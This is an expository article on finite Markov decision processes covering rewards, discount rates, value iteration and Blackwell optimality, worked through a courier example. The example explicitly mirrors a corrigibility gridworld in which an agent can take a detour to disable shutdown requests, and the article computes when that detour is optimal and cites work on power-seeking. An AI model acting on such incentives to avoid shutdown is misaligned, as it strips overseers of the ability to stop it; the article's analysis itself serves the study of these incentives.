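# Which actions a goal makes optimal in a finite Markov decision process

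## Finite Markov decision processes, rewards and values

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of decisions. At each step, the decision-maker, called the agent, is in some state and takes an action. The next state depends on the action and on chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, which can mean giving up some reward now to get more later. The process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. People use the model in fields including ecology and telecommunications, and it is the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

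In a finite Markov decision process, the rewards and the discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count, determine which actions are best in each state. Some actions are best because they earn reward directly, others only because of the states they lead to. A change in the rewards may change the best action, and an agent that expects the change may have reason to prepare for it or prevent it.

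The mathematician Richard Bellman named the model in *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957). His example was a machine that may produce a good item, produce a defective one or break down, with probabilities that depend on its age. At every stage the owner decides whether to keep producing, inspect or replace parts, aiming for the lowest expected cost. Around the same time, Ronald Howard was working on catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears, Roebuck. Howard (2002) recalled that the best mailing policy balanced expected immediate return against the effect on future states, instead of maximizing immediate return alone, for a predicted gain of several million dollars a year. The work led him to a general solution method, which he published in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960).

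### States, actions and the Markov property

For each state s and action a, the transition probability P(s' | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s', and these probabilities add up to 1 over all s'. The modeller decides what counts as an action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives as examples the voltages in a robot arm's motors and the decision to go to graduate school. Time steps are stages of decision and can differ in length.

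Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel to a depot. At Start, the courier has two actions. "Direct" leads to a corridor, where on the next step the courier halts permanently with probability p and otherwise reaches the depot. "Switch" leads to a switch room, then to the same corridor made safe, and then to the depot with certainty. The only reward is 10 for delivery.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
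|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | corridor | 1 | 0 |
| Start | switch | switch room | 1 | 0 |
| corridor | go on | depot | 1 − p | 10 |
| corridor | go on | stopped | p | 0 |
| switch room | go on | safe corridor | 1 | 0 |
| safe corridor | go on | depot | 1 | 10 |
| depot | stay | depot | 1 | 0 |
| stopped | stay | stopped | 1 | 0 |

The puzzle has the same structure as a gridworld (a toy environment of square tiles) in Hudson (2025), *Corrigibility Transformation*. To reach its target, the agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables these requests.

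The "Markov" in the name refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The textbook chapter treats this as a restriction on what may count as a state, rather than as a claim about the world. A state has to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In the courier example, the corridor and the safe corridor are the same stretch of floor, but if they were a single state, the chance of coming to a halt there would depend on whether the courier had been through the switch room earlier, and the assumption would fail. Making them separate states fixes this because the setting of the switch is then part of the state.

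*Markov Decision Problems*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the Markov property with classical mechanics. Given the torques on a rigid body, its current position and momentum are enough to predict its motion, but its position alone is not. Once both are known, its earlier positions add nothing.

So a modeller can usually get the Markov property by putting more information into the state, but this increases the number of states. Six states are enough for the courier, while backgammon has about 10²⁰, and the textbook chapter estimates that solving the game exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of its day. For most interesting problems, real programs only approximate the optimal agent defined below.

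Under the textbook's rule, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including the calculation of the reward. Hudson makes the agent's goal a component of the state, so that it can change while the agent acts. He therefore splits each action into a *base action*, which acts on the environment, and a decision to accept or refuse a change of goal. When the goal is fixed, there is no change to accept or refuse, so every action is a base action, as all of the courier's are.

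### Rewards, discounting and goals

A reward function R attaches a number to each step. It comes in three forms, which differ in how much of the step the number can depend on:

- R(s), a reward for being in a state;
- R(s, a), a reward for taking an action in a state;
- R(s, a, s'), a reward for a whole transition, including the state in which it ends.

The courier's reward needs the last form. Going on from the corridor earns 10 if the step ends at the depot and 0 if it does not, so the state and the action together do not fix the number. One can average over the outcomes, though, and get an expected reward for the state and action:

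r(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) × R(s, a, s'), summed over all next states s'.

For the corridor, r is (1 − p) × 10 + p × 0 = 10(1 − p). An agent that cares only about expected totals needs no reward information beyond r to choose well. But r depends on the probability p, so making the corridor safer changes r but not R.

Whether rewards are attached to transitions, states or state-action pairs mostly doesn't matter when modelling a single task. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that a process with rewards on transitions can be converted into an equivalent one with rewards on states or state-action pairs by adding some states. The choice does matter when asking which reward functions are equivalent. Suppose p = 0.5. Rewards of 10 for reaching the depot and 0 for coming to a halt average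 5, and so do rewards of 12 and −2. The two reward functions therefore give the same action-values (the expected total that follows an action), yet at p = 0 the first gives 10 for the corridor step and the second gives 12. If rewards can depend only on states and actions, the action-values determine the reward function uniquely.

Potential shaping, a standard way to change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal, raises the same issue. It takes any function Φ of states that is zero at terminal states and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where γ is the discount rate, defined next. Because the added term depends on the next state, shaping may turn a reward function of the form R(s) into one that no longer has that form. Skalse and colleagues note that, for most processes, restricting rewards to the simpler forms rules out some shaping terms and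 leaves others available.

Rewards arrive over time, and the agent needs a single number to maximise. The *return* is the discounted sum

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and the *discount rate* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now carries the weight γᵏ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, the rate for the courier throughout, the next reward counts in full, the one after it at 0.9, and the tenth at about 0.39. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite: a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at this rate. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the usual word for that case is *myopic*.

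Hudson calls the pair of a reward function and a discount factor, G = (R, γ), a *goal*. Everyday speech and much of the reinforcement learning literature use the word for the reward alone. The pair is better for asking what an agent has reason to do, because the reward function alone does not determine it. For example, suppose an agent can have either a reward of 1 on the next step or a reward of 2 on the step after. The later reward is worth 2γ, so with the same R, an agent with γ above 0.5 waits and an agent with γ below 0.5 does not.

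A *terminal state* is one that the agent cannot leave and in which all further rewards are 0. The depot and the stopped state are both terminal. Once the courier reaches the depot, it formally stays there for ever and earns nothing more. This convention lets one formula for the return cover both tasks that end and tasks that go on indefinitely.

The courier earns nothing for reaching the switch room, so any reason it has to go there must come from the delivery. This follows the advice in the textbook chapter, which gives the example that a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, because otherwise it may find a way to take pieces and lose the game.

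### Policies, values and the courier's two actions

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The courier has a choice only at Start, so there are exactly two deterministic policies, one that goes direct and one that goes through the switch room. Every other policy chooses between them at random.

Two functions measure how well a policy does. The *state value* V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π. The *action-value* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π from then on. Van Roy (2025), in *Value Functions*, gives the link between them:

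Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s' | s, a) × V^π(s'), summed over all next states s'.

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. If a state has only one action, the state's value equals that action's value. Terminal states have value 0, so the values along the courier's route can be calculated by starting at the end and working backwards.

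| Quantity | p = 0 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| V(depot), V(stopped) | 0 | 0 |
| V(corridor) | 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 |
| **Q(Start, direct)** | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = **9** | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = **4.5** |
| V(safe corridor) | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 |
| V(switch room) | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| **Q(Start, switch)** | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = **8.1** | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = **8.1** |

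The detour takes one extra step, so its reward is discounted by another factor of 0.9, which reduces its value from 9 to 8.1. This value is the same in both columns because nothing on the detour depends on p, while the value of the direct route halves. The table doesn't specify a policy because the courier never returns to Start and has no choices after leaving it, so these action-values hold for every policy. In a process with later choices, they would depend on the policy.

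An *optimal policy* is one whose value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Every finite process has at least one, though this is not obvious, since different policies might be best from different states. All optimal policies share the same value functions, V* and Q*. An *optimal action* is an action with the highest Q* in its state, and a goal *incentivises* an action when the action is optimal for that goal. A policy that gives positive probability only to optimal actions is optimal, which follows from the Bellman optimality equation for V*.

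At p = 0, the courier's goal incentivises going direct, and V*(Start) is 9. At p = 0.5, it incentivises the switch, and V*(Start) is 8.1. The goal, given by R and γ, is the same in both cases, and only the corridor's transition probabilities differ. Which actions are optimal therefore depends on both the goal and the transition probabilities, so anyone inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour has to know those probabilities.

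The *advantage* of an action is its action-value minus the value of the state, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). It measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Suppose that p = 0 and the courier tosses a fair coin at Start to choose between going direct and taking the switch. The value of Start under this policy is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 8.55, so going direct has an advantage of 0.45 and the switch has an advantage of −0.45. Under an optimal policy, optimal actions have advantage 0 and all others have negative advantage. The switch then has an advantage of −0.9 when p = 0, and the direct route has an advantage of −3.6 when p = 0.5.

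### Visit distributions

The calculation so far adds up rewards step by step through time. One can also add them up state by state, and for comparing many reward functions in the same environment that is often more convenient. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the *visit distribution* f of a policy π from a starting state s as a list of numbers, one for each state. The entry for state x is

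f(x) = Σ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in x at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

It is the expected number of visits to x, with later visits counting for less. The count begins at t = 0, so the starting state contributes a full visit straight away. These are the courier's two visit distributions from Start:

| State | Going direct | Going by the switch room |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
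| corridor | 0.9 | 0 |
| switch room | 0 | 0.9 |
| safe corridor | 0 | 0.81 |
| depot | 8.1 × (1 − p) | 7.29 |
| stopped | 8.1 × p | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The large entries come from the terminal states. On the direct route the courier reaches one of them at time 2 and stays there, which contributes 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 visits, divided between the depot and the stopped state according to p. Total visits equal 1/(1 − γ) for every policy in every process, which is 10 here, so a policy can only change how the visits are distributed among the states.

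If the reward depends only on the state, so that each visit to x earns R(x), the value of a policy is its visit distribution multiplied entry by entry with the rewards and summed:

V^π(s) = Σ f(x) × R(x), where the sum is over all states x. If we write the rewards as a vector r, this becomes V = f · r.

This identity is useful because it separates the visit distribution, which depends on the environment, the policy and γ, from the rewards, which appear only in r. To find the best policy for a new reward function, one can keep the same list of visit distributions and look for the one whose product with the new r is largest. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, a policy is optimal if and only if its visit distribution is optimal from every state. The visit distribution can also be written in matrix form. Let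 T be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under π, with one column for each state the agent leaves, and let e be the vector with 1 for the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The sum over time is then a geometric series, so f = (I − γT)⁻¹e, where I is the identity matrix.

The identity does not apply directly to the courier's reward, which is defined on transitions, but here it does apply to the averaged reward r(s, a). Each corridor offers only one action, so the average depends on the state alone. It is 10(1 − p) in the corridor, 10 in the safe corridor and 0 everywhere else. The direct route is then worth 0.9 × 10(1 − p), which is 9 at p = 0 and 4.5 at p = 0.5, and the detour is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, as before. When a state that earns reward offers several actions with different rewards, the same method works with one entry for each state-action pair.

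Conventions for terminal states differ, and the difference can change which action is optimal. For Turner and colleagues, a terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave, and it goes on earning its reward at every step. If the depot is such a state with a reward of 10, then at p = 0 the direct route is worth 8.1 × 10 = 81 and the detour 7.29 × 10 = 72.9. Both values are nine times the old figures, so the courier still goes direct. This agreement depends on the depot being the only source of reward. If the switch room also has a reward of 2, with p still 0, the two conventions disagree. When rewards come once, on arrival, the detour is worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1 against 9 for the direct route, so the courier should take the detour. When every step spent in a state earns that state's reward, the detour is worth 0.9 × 2 + 72.9 = 74.7 against 81, so the courier should go direct.

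## How a reward function and a discount rate rank the actions in a state

The courier never returns to a state it has left, so we can find the values of its states by starting at the depot and working backwards. Most processes have loops and no such starting point. If a robot passes the same junction many times, the junction's value depends on the values of other states, which in turn depend on the junction's value.

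### The Bellman optimality equation

The way round this is to treat the values of all the states as unknowns and to write one equation for each state:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s' | s, a) × V*(s') ], where the sum is over all next states s'.

The expression in square brackets is Q*(s, a), so the value of a state is the value of its best action. For a fixed policy, the policy's own choice replaces the maximum, which makes the equations linear, and inverting a matrix solves them. The equations with the maximum are nonlinear, so solving them takes another method.

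For γ below 1, V* is the only solution of this system, as Van Roy states. An agent with a table of Q* can act without further planning by looking up its current state and taking the action with the largest entry.

### Value iteration

Value iteration solves the equations by repeated substitution. It starts with any guess for the values, such as 0 everywhere, substitutes the guess into the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next guess. Each pass over all the states is called a sweep. For the courier at p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the sweeps go as follows.

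| Sweep | Corridor | Safe corridor | Switch room | Start | Better action at Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 4.5 | direct |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | switch |

Further sweeps don't change the numbers. When the initial guess is 0, the numbers after k sweeps are the best expected returns for an agent with k steps left. With two steps left, the courier can reach the depot only by the direct route, but with three it also has time for the detour, which is better at this p.

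The method converges in general because each sweep shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its size. When two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the expected value of the next state after any action also differs by at most d. The immediate reward is the same under both guesses, so after discounting, the action's value differs by at most γd. The highest action value in a state cannot differ by more than the largest difference for any single action, so after the sweep the two new guesses differ by at most γd in every state. Mathematicians call a step with this property a contraction.

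Because each sweep is a contraction, the change from one sweep to the next is at most γ times the previous change, so the values converge to a solution of the equation. There is only one solution, because a sweep would leave two different solutions unchanged, but the contraction requires it to bring them closer together. After k sweeps, the distance from V* is at most γᵏ times the initial distance.

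The guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1. If every expected reward lies between −10 and 10, no value exceeds 10/(1 − γ) in size, so a first guess of 0 is wrong by at most 100 at γ = 0.9 and at most 1,000 at γ = 0.99. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99. The courier example needs only three sweeps because its process has no loops outside the terminal states. The argument fails at γ = 1, where the depot's equation becomes V = 0 + V, which every number satisfies.

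### Why a fixed action in each state is enough

In a finite discounted problem, an agent can maximize its expected return by choosing actions based only on its current state. Remembering its route, randomizing its choices or tracking the time can't increase that return further.

No policy, however complicated, has a value above V*(s) when started in state s. By the Bellman equation, each action's expected reward plus the discounted expected V* of the next state is at most V*(s). Choosing an action at random gives an average of these sums, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Remembering the past doesn't help either, because by the Markov property the past has no effect on what an action leads to from the current state. The same bound applies at every later state, so for any k, the expected discounted reward from the first k steps plus γᵏ times the expected V* of the state reached is at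 most V*(s). As k grows, the γᵏ term goes to 0 and the expected discounted reward approaches the policy's value, which is therefore at most V*(s).

For each state, we can choose one action that attains the maximum and always take it there. Every inequality in the argument then becomes an equality, so this one policy has value exactly V*(s) from every starting state s. The policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

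The argument depends on each state having a best action, which is guaranteed because there are finitely many actions. If an agent could instead choose any positive whole number n and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n, choosing n + 1 would always be better than choosing n, so no policy would be optimal.

Ranking actions by state alone also requires an infinite horizon. Van Roy points out that when an agent maximises total reward over a fixed number of steps, the optimal policy typically changes as the end approaches. In the table above, a courier at Start should go direct with two steps left but switch with three. With discounting and no deadline, the courier faces the same decision problem every time it is at Start.

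### Incentives, ties and the action gap

Since V* is unique, Q* is unique too. There can still be several optimal policies, because more than one action may have the highest Q* in a state. The goal then incentivises all of these actions, and an optimal agent may take any of them or choose among them at random. An optimal agent therefore won't necessarily take an action that its goal incentivises. A goal *strictly incentivises* an action if that action alone has the highest Q* in the state.

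The *action gap* measures how strong a strict incentive is. It is the highest Q* in the state minus the second-highest, so it is 0 when two actions tie for best. It equals the expected discounted reward lost by taking the second-best action once and acting optimally afterwards. At γ = 0.9, the courier's gap is 0.9 in favour of going direct when p = 0, and 3.6 in favour of the switch when p = 0.5.

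Repeated mistakes add up according to how often the agent makes them. If π is a deterministic policy and f is its visit distribution from s, then

V*(s) − V^π(s) = Σ f(x) × [ V*(x) − Q*(x, π(x)) ], where the sum is over all states x.

The courier visits Start only once, so a wrong turn there reduces its return by exactly the gap. An agent that stays in a single state forever can repeat its mistake at every step. If it chooses between rewards of 1 and 0.9 each time, the gap is only 0.1, but at γ = 0.9 always choosing the smaller reward reduces its total discounted reward by 0.1 × 10 = 1.

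Doubling every reward doubles every gap between action values but does not change the ranking of the actions. One can therefore compare gaps across states under one goal, but comparing them across two goals requires a common scale for the rewards.

The same goal can make different actions optimal in different states, as an example from Van Roy shows. A queue has room for twenty waiting customers, each of whom costs 1 per time step, and turning a customer away costs 500. A new customer arrives with probability 0.5 at each step. Slow service is free and finishes serving a customer with probability 0.4 per step, while fast service costs 30 per step and does so with probability 0.7. At γ = 0.99, slow service is optimal when up to 12 customers are waiting, and fast service is optimal when more are waiting.

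Turner and colleagues prove that if one draws the rewards of the states from a continuous distribution, then for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the probability that two different visit distributions tie for best from a given state is zero. Two actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities still tie, since they give the same visit distribution. But people do not choose rewards at random. They often put a reward on one outcome and 0 on everything else, as in the courier's case, which easily produces ties.

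### The discount rate as half of the goal

Let the depot reward be any positive number D, and leave p and γ open. Delivery comes on the second step of the direct route and on the third step of the detour, so

Q*(Start, direct) = γ(1 − p)D

Q*(Start, switch) = γ²D.

For γ above 0, dividing both by γD leaves 1 − p for the direct route and γ for the detour. The courier should therefore switch exactly when γ is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as

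p > 1 − γ.

The two actions tie at p = 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.1, so the courier goes direct at p = 0 and takes the other action at p = 0.5.

One can read the discount rate γ as the chance of surviving each step, since a discount rate of 0.9 has the same effect on expected reward as a 10% risk that everything ends before the next step. The detour takes one extra step, so it adds a risk of 1 − γ. The direct route carries the risk p of a halt in the corridor. The courier should take the route with the smaller risk.

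D cancels out of the comparison because both routes lead to the same reward. Raising the delivery reward from 10 to 1,000 therefore won't make the courier more careful. But the value lost by taking the wrong route is γD × |p − (1 − γ)|, so that loss becomes a hundred times as large. D cancels only if delivery is the only source of reward.

The discount rate does change the choice. Here are the values at p = 0.05 and D = 10.

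| γ | Q*(Start, direct) | Q*(Start, switch) | Optimal at Start | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | both | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 2.5 | direct | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 8.55 | 8.1 | direct | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 9.025 | 9.025 | both | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.405 | 9.801 | switch | 0.396 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reverses the courier's choice, even though the rewards and the corridor stay the same. This matters in practice because a discount rate often has little to do with anyone's preferences. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that in some applications it is an artificial parameter used to make a learning algorithm converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates. An engineer who raises γ for such a reason still changes the goal, just as they would by editing the rewards.

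When the goal is myopic (γ = 0), the courier at Start is indifferent between switching and going direct for every p, because neither action earns any reward on the next step. Switching earns reward only through the later delivery, which has no weight at γ = 0.

Turner and colleagues handle this case differently. In their model the reward belongs to the current state, so at γ = 0 the agent's return is just the reward of the state it is already in, and every policy would be optimal. To avoid this, they define a policy as optimal at γ = 0 if it is optimal for all sufficiently small positive γ. Under this definition, the courier has a strict preference instead of a tie. If p is below 1, the threshold 1 − γ exceeds p for small enough γ, so the courier goes direct. If p = 1, the direct route never delivers anything, so the courier takes the other route. Claims about what myopic agents do therefore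 depend on the definition used.

### More than one change of mind

As γ rises from 0 to 1, the courier's best action changes at most once, from going direct to taking the switch. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that in other MDPs the best action can change more than once, so a single threshold does not always separate impatient agents from patient ones.

In one example, the first action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The second gives nothing immediately, then 6, then −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The two are equal at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. Below 1/4, the first action is better because the 6 is discounted too heavily. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the second is better because the 6 counts for more and the later loss of 8 still counts for little. Above 1/2, the first is better again because the loss counts for enough to bring the second action's value below 1.

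Longer sequences of rewards can produce any number of reversals. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any odd number N and any N − 1 values of γ, there is a process with N + 1 states and two actions in which the optimal action changes at exactly those values.

For a process of fixed size, the number of reversals is limited. The December 2020 version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that, for a given reward function, the difference in value between two visit distributions is either always 0 or equal to 0 for at most 2|S| − 1 values of γ strictly between 0 and 1, where |S| is the number of states. A later version uses a slightly weaker bound of 2|S| + 1, from Lippman (1968). At any γ where the optimal policy changes, the policies that are optimal just below and just above it are both optimal, because values vary continuously with γ. The courier's tie at γ = 0.95 is an example.

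### Environments in which the discount rate can matter

In some environments the discount rate makes no difference to the best action, whatever the rewards. Turner and colleagues work out which these are for deterministic environments with rewards on states. Call the states that an agent can reach from s in one step the children of s. There is a reward function whose optimal action at s₀ changes with γ if and only if s₀ has children x and y, and y has a child z that is not a child of x, such that at least one of these conditions holds:

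- z is not a child of s₀;
- x is not a child of itself, and y is not a child of x.

When z is not a child of s₀, a suitable reward function assigns a modest reward to x and a larger one to z. An impatient agent goes to x, while a patient one goes to y to reach z.

The condition fails, for example, when all children of s₀ have the same children as one another. The choice at s₀ then affects only the next state's reward, so the agent should pick the child with the highest reward at any γ above 0. The condition also fails when s₀ leads to two terminal states, x and y, each of which gives its own reward at every step forever. The only child of y is y itself, so z has to be y. But y is a child of s₀, and x is a child of itself, so both conditions fail. The agent compares R(x)/(1 − γ) with R(y)/(1 − γ), and γ cannot change which is larger.

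When p = 0, the courier's environment is deterministic and meets the condition, with the corridor as x, the switch room as y and the safe corridor as z. The safe corridor is a child of neither the corridor nor Start. One suitable reward function assigns 1 to the corridor, 2 to the safe corridor and 0 to every other state. The direct route then has value γ and the detour has value 2γ², so the courier should take the detour when γ is above 0.5.

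The theorem guarantees only that some such reward function exists. The courier's actual reward is not such a function at p = 0, since 10γ exceeds 10γ² for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem also does not cover random environments. At p = 0.05 the corridor is random, and the delivery reward alone makes the choice depend on γ.

This is Theorem 5.3 in the December 2020 version of the paper, but in the later version 5.3 is a lemma about the continuity of a measure of power. The theorem is F.128 in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, where Turner comments that most deterministic environments easily satisfy the condition.

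Changes in the reward can also cancel a change in the discount rate. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function R, and any two discount rates γ and γ' strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reward function R' that has the same optimal policies at γ' as R has at γ. Their construction takes the optimal values V* under the old goal and sets

R'(s) = V*(s) − γ' × max over a of Σ P(s' | s, a) × V*(s').

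With these rewards, the old V* solves the Bellman equation at the new discount rate. The ranking of actions by the expected V* of the next state and the optimal policies stay the same.

The courier switches at p = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, and new rewards can make it switch at γ' = 0.9. Under the old goal, Start is worth 9.801, the switch room 9.9, the corridor 9.5 and the safe corridor 10. The new rewards are 9.801 − 0.9 × 9.9 = 0.891 at Start and 9.9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.9 in the switch room, while those in the two corridors stay at 9.5 and 10. At γ' = 0.9, the detour is then worth 9.801 and the direct route 9.441. The courier receives the reward at Start on either route, so it is the 0.9 in the switch room that offsets the heavier discounting.

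An observer who sees the courier take the switch at p = 0.05 therefore cannot tell whether the courier has a high discount rate and is rewarded only for delivery, or has a lower discount rate and is also rewarded for visiting the switch room.

### Blackwell optimality

If a task has no natural discount rate, one can look for a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*, after David Blackwell, who showed in 1962 that every finite process has one.

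Grand-Clément and Petrik's proof starts with a fixed policy, whose values solve a system of linear equations with coefficients that contain γ. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the values of two policies in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either 0 for every γ or 0 at only finitely many points. There are finitely many states and finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so there is a largest such point below 1. Between that point and 1, the ranking of these policies in each state does not change, so a policy that is optimal for one γ in that range is optimal for every γ in it.

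For the courier, the value of the detour minus the value of the direct route is 10γ(γ − (1 − p)). This is 0 at γ = 0 and at γ = 1 − p. If p is positive, the difference is positive for all γ between 1 − p and 1, so taking the detour is Blackwell-optimal however small the risk in the corridor. If p = 0, the difference is negative for all γ strictly between 0 and 1, so taking the direct route is Blackwell-optimal.

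Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the smallest discount rate above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. For the courier, it is 1 − p when p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it is 0.95 at p = 0.05 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. Because it approaches 1 as p approaches 0, no single discount rate below 1 is high enough for every environment.

The definition requires every policy that is optimal at a γ above the Blackwell discount factor to be Blackwell-optimal. It is not enough that one particular policy stays optimal. Their example with the payments of 6 and −8 has a third action, worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The immediate payment of 1 is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but at γ = 3/4 the third action is also worth 1. Solving the problem at γ = 3/4 might therefore give the third action, which is not Blackwell-optimal, so the Blackwell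 discount factor of the example is 3/4 and not 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik report that earlier papers often overlooked the difference between one policy staying optimal and all optimal policies being Blackwell-optimal.

They also derive an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor from the number of states, the size of the rewards and a common denominator m for the rewards and probabilities. The bound is 1 − η, where

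η = 1 / (2 × N^(N/2 + 2) × (L + 1)^N), with N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2|S| × r∞ × m^(2|S|) × 4^|S|.

Here r∞ is the largest absolute value of any reward after multiplication by m. The bound holds for every finite process with rational rewards and probabilities, but it can be extremely loose. For the courier at p = 0.05, with six states, m = 20 and r∞ = 200, η is smaller than 10⁻²⁵⁶, although any γ above 0.95 is enough. Value iteration would be impractical at a discount rate so near 1. Linear programming can still solve the problem in polynomial time, because its running time grows with the logarithm of 1/η. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that tighter bounds are possible, particularly for specific kinds of process.

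### Average reward as the limiting case

Another way to avoid a discount rate is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless future. A policy's average reward is the limit, as T grows, of its expected total reward over T steps divided by T. For a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, multiplying the discounted return by 1 − γ and letting γ go to 1 gives the same number. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) uses this fact in its study of processes with uncertain transition probabilities.

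Van Roy gives a more detailed version. For γ close to 1,

V^π(s) ≈ λ/(1 − γ) + b,

where λ is the average reward from s and b, the *bias*, is the total by which rewards exceed or fall short of that average over time. The error vanishes as γ goes to 1. Because 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit, any difference in λ eventually outweighs any difference in b. A Blackwell-optimal policy must therefore have the highest possible average reward.

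The converse fails in the courier example. The courier receives at most one payment, which averages to 0 over an endless future. Both routes therefore have an average reward of 0 for every p, so going direct is average-optimal even if the corridor stops the courier 99 times in 100. Rewards received in any finite stretch of time do not affect the average, so nothing that happens during a task that ends can affect it.

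Van Roy's remedy is to maximise the average first and then the bias. The courier's bias at Start is its expected total reward without discounting, which is 10(1 − p) on the direct route and 10 on the detour. The detour therefore has the higher bias whenever p is positive. At p = 0 the two routes tie again, because delivery time doesn't matter without discounting. Only the direct route is Blackwell optimal in that case, because its discounted value, 10γ, is greater than the detour's, 10γ², for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

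| Criterion | Optimal at Start, p = 0 | Optimal at Start, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | both | both |
| Average reward, then bias | both | switch |
| Blackwell optimality | direct | switch |

Average reward is more informative for tasks that never finish. In Van Roy's example, a robot mops a hallway of five cells. Each cell has a 10% chance of a spill at every step, and each uncleaned spill reduces the reward by 1 per step. When the floor is clean, the policy that maximises first the average reward and then the bias sends the robot to the middle cell to wait for the next spill.

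The courier's problem would also be of this kind if the depot gave a reward of 10 at every step forever. The average reward per step would be 10(1 − p) on the direct route and 10 on the detour, so the detour would be better on average reward alone for any positive p. Under discounting, the threshold would stay at p = 1 − γ, because repeating the reward forever multiplies the value of both routes by the same factor.

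Grand-Clément and Petrik note that a tiny change in a policy can cause a large jump in its average reward. Suppose the depot gives a reward of 10 at every step and the courier can also wait at Start. A policy that waits with probability 0.999 at each step and otherwise takes the detour has an average of 10, because it eventually reaches the depot, while a policy that always waits has an average of 0. Discounted return doesn't jump in this way. Under any discount rate below 1, the policy's value falls smoothly to 0 as the probability of waiting rises to 1.

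## Instrumental and terminal reasons for an action

Q* shows which of the courier's two actions is better, but not why. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

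A *terminal reason* for an action comes from reward for the action itself, while an *instrumental reason* comes from the later reward that the action makes possible. There are at least three ways to make this distinction precise, and they classify some cases differently.

### Splitting the action-value

The simplest way to separate instrumental from terminal reasons is to split Q* into its two terms. In this "share account", the expected immediate reward is the terminal part and the discounted value of the next state is the instrumental part. Marklund and colleagues divide states in a similar way, with terminal goals in the reward function and instrumental goals in the value function. At Start, both of the courier's actions earn 0 immediately, so their values at p = 0.5, 8.1 for the switch and 4.5 for the direct route, are entirely instrumental. In the corridor, going on earns an expected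 5 immediately and leads only to terminal states, so the reason for it is entirely terminal.

A choice depends on differences between actions, so one can also compare the two actions term by term. Suppose that the switch room gives a reward of 2 on arrival. At p = 0.5 the switch is then better by 10.1 − 4.5 = 5.6, of which 2 is terminal and 3.6 instrumental. At p = 0 the terminal advantage is still 2, but the delay gives the switch an instrumental disadvantage of 0.9.

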